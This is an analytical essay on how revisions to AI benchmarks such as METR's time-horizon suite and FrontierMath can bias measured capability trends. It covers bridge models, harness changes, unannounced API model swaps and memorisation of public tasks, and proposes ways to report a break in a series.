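For the seven models with horizons on both versions, the revisions steepen the trend by 0.55 doublings a year. Adding the three oldest models with their old horizons reduces the increase to 0.05, because the denominator of the slope formula grows more than eightfold. The average release date also moves back to the middle of 2023, between the two GPT-4 models, so the effects of their lower horizons on the slope nearly cancel. An increase of 0.05 doublings a year would shorten a doubling time of 196 days to about 190. METR's own fit used more models, but the same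 three points anchor both of its trend lines.

Nobody has run the three oldest models on version 1.1, so its effect on their horizons is unknown. If it had halved them, roughly as it did for the two GPT-4 models, the same calculation would give a doubling time of about 174 days. If it had doubled them, the doubling time would be about 210 days. There is some reason to expect smaller changes, since all 73 new tasks came from the HCAST collection, while the very short tasks that matter most for GPT-2 and GPT-3 belong to a separate set.

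Joining the series can also create a false acceleration. GPT-3.5 kept its old horizon while the first GPT-4's dropped by 35%, which makes progress between them look 0.6 doublings smaller. This artificially slow stretch comes before the steeper rise after 2023. METR noted that the joined trend was slightly less linear than the original.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) extended the Epoch Capabilities Index back to March 2022 with a GPT-3.5 result from an earlier analysis, and that result deserves similar caution. If the value were too high for the current scale, early progress would look too slow and the later speed-up too large. But the study repeated its comparison of fitted curves, leaving out each model in turn. It also found acceleration in METR's horizons and in a separate mathematics index, so its conclusion does not depend on GPT-3.5 alone.

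### Other biases and their directions

Re-running only the notable old models tends to make a trend too steep. A trend through record-holders uses the best model at each date, but the best old model on the new version may be one that nobody re-ran. The old record is then too low, while the recent record comes from a fuller set of models. The number of models that set a record at release fell from 17 in METR's version 1.0 to 11 in version 1.1.

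This effect is probably small for METR. Among the five newer models with both horizons, the shift had a standard deviation of 0.21 doublings. If three old models were equally capable and METR re-ran only one, it would underestimate the best of the three by about 0.18 doublings on average, or 12%. Over the six and a half doublings from GPT-4 Turbo to Claude Opus 4.5, that error would shorten the doubling time by less than 3%.

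*How to game the METR plot* criticises METR for adding only new models that it expects to advance the frontier. METR replies that it prioritises evaluations that inform risk assessments and that, once a model is public, it publishes every estimate it can stand behind. Leaving out weak new models doesn't affect a trend fitted to record-setting models, but the trend will be slightly too flat if METR skips a model that would unexpectedly have set a record.

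A harness built for new models also steepens the measured trend if it lowers old models' scores, as METR's new software apparently did with GPT-4o. METR now chooses a scaffold for each model after trying it on a small set of practice tasks. This should reduce the bias if METR puts as much effort into old models as into new ones. Running new models in an old harness flattens the trend by lowering the new models' scores, as happened with the eight that ran out of output allowance.

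Requests for an old model sometimes go to a newer one. After the GPT-4 withdrawals, Make planned to send requests for those models to GPT-4.1, though the old names could still appear in users' menus. Microsoft planned to move customers from the November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo to the April 2024 version. An evaluator who didn't notice the switch would record the newer model's score as the old model's. That score would usually be higher, so the trend would look flatter.

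Hosts also change models without announcing it. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) checked 189 hosted models every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes across 29 of them (15%). Of these changes, 34 affected open-weight models, so evaluators can be sure that an open-weight model is unchanged only if they run the weights themselves. Such changes could bias a trend in either direction. For example, if a host has fixed a bug since the original test, the old model's score will rise on the re-run, and the evaluator may wrongly attribute the rise to the new version of the benchmark.

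Training on public items usually makes the trend too steep, because only models trained after the items appeared can have seen them. Re-running old models does not remove the newer models' advantage. Giving new models the old version of a benchmark may increase it, since the old items have been public for longer. OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified and found that newer models could reproduce some of the original fixes.

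METR's data give a sense of how large the bias could be. Solutions to 34 of its 228 tasks are public. METR (2026) compared Claude Opus 4.6 with Claude Opus 4.5 on those that the older model had not fully mastered. The success rate rose from 0% with Opus 4.5 to 100% with Opus 4.6 on a task that involved training a small chatbot, and from 25% to 100% on another.

Claude Opus 4.6's horizon drops 40% without the public tasks. If memorisation explained the whole drop, and GPT-4 Turbo's horizon did not depend on those tasks, the doubling time between the two models would be about 3.9 months instead of 3.5. This is a worst case, since Anthropic denies training on the tasks and Claude Opus 4.6 is also unusually good at similar optimisation problems elsewhere.

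### How to report a break

A chart should mark the date of the revision and show which version each score came from. If both versions have enough models, analysts can fit a line on each side:

score = a + b × t before the break, and score = a′ + b′ × t after it.

In the example of four models with scores of 20, 30, 46 and 56, a single line gives a slope of 12.4 points a year. Separate lines give 10 on each side and put the 6 extra points in a jump between them, but that jump could also include real progress. Epoch AI's study of acceleration found that three of its four measures were best described by one line for reasoning models and another for the rest, with both a jump and a steeper slope. If a benchmark had changed its harness just as reasoning models arrived, we could not tell from its scores alone how much of the change came from the harness and how much from the models.

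Separate lines also give less precise slopes. Splitting a long, evenly spaced series in the middle makes the standard error of each slope about 2.8 times that of a single line's slope. A series with only three or four models on each side may not support two slopes, and showing the points without a line across the break is then more honest.

Analysts who need a comparison across the break can estimate the missing score separately from each bridge model and use the smallest and largest estimates as a range. They can check this method against GPT-4 Turbo's actual horizon under version 1.1. Each row below assumes that version 1.1 would have changed GPT-4 Turbo's 8.5-minute horizon by the same proportion as the bridge model's.

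| Bridge model | Change from version 1.0 | Estimated GPT-4 Turbo horizon | Doubling time to Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | −35% | 5.5 minutes | 4.2 months |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | +7% | 9.1 minutes | 4.8 months |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | +11% | 9.4 minutes | 4.8 months |
| Claude Opus 4 | +18% | 10.0 minutes | 4.9 months |
| o3 | +29% | 10.9 minutes | 5.1 months |
| GPT-5 | +55% | 13.2 minutes | 5.3 months |

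The estimates range from 4.2 to 5.3 months, but the actual figure on version 1.1 is 3.8. All six bridge models give estimates that are too high. The five newer ones wrongly predict a rise in GPT-4 Turbo's horizon, so using them is less accurate than keeping its old value, which gave 4.7 months. The closest estimate comes from the other GPT-4, the only bridge model of similar ability. Without it, the range would start at 4.8 months, so the result depends on one model.

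Letting the shift vary with ability helps only a little. A straight line fitted to the six shifts against the old horizons, both on logarithmic scales, gives 4.4 months. A missing model's shift could therefore have been larger or smaller than any of those observed. Assuming a drop twice the size of the first GPT-4's on the logarithmic scale would have extended the range of estimates to 3.8 months, just enough to include the right answer, but nobody could have known in advance how much to widen it.

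A firmer range is possible when part of a percentage-scored benchmark stays the same and someone kept the old model's marks for each item. Let k be the share of the new version that consists of unchanged items, and u the share of those that the old model solved. If the harness is also unchanged, the model's score on the new version must lie between

ku and ku + (1 − k),

depending on whether it would fail or solve every changed item. On FrontierMath's Tiers 1–3, 172 of the 295 problems in version 2 are unchanged, so k is 58%. An old model that solved 30% of them would score between 17% and 59% on the new version, apart from chance differences between runs. If a newer model scores 80%, at least 21 points of its lead cannot come from the corrections. If it scores 50%, the data do not show which model is better.
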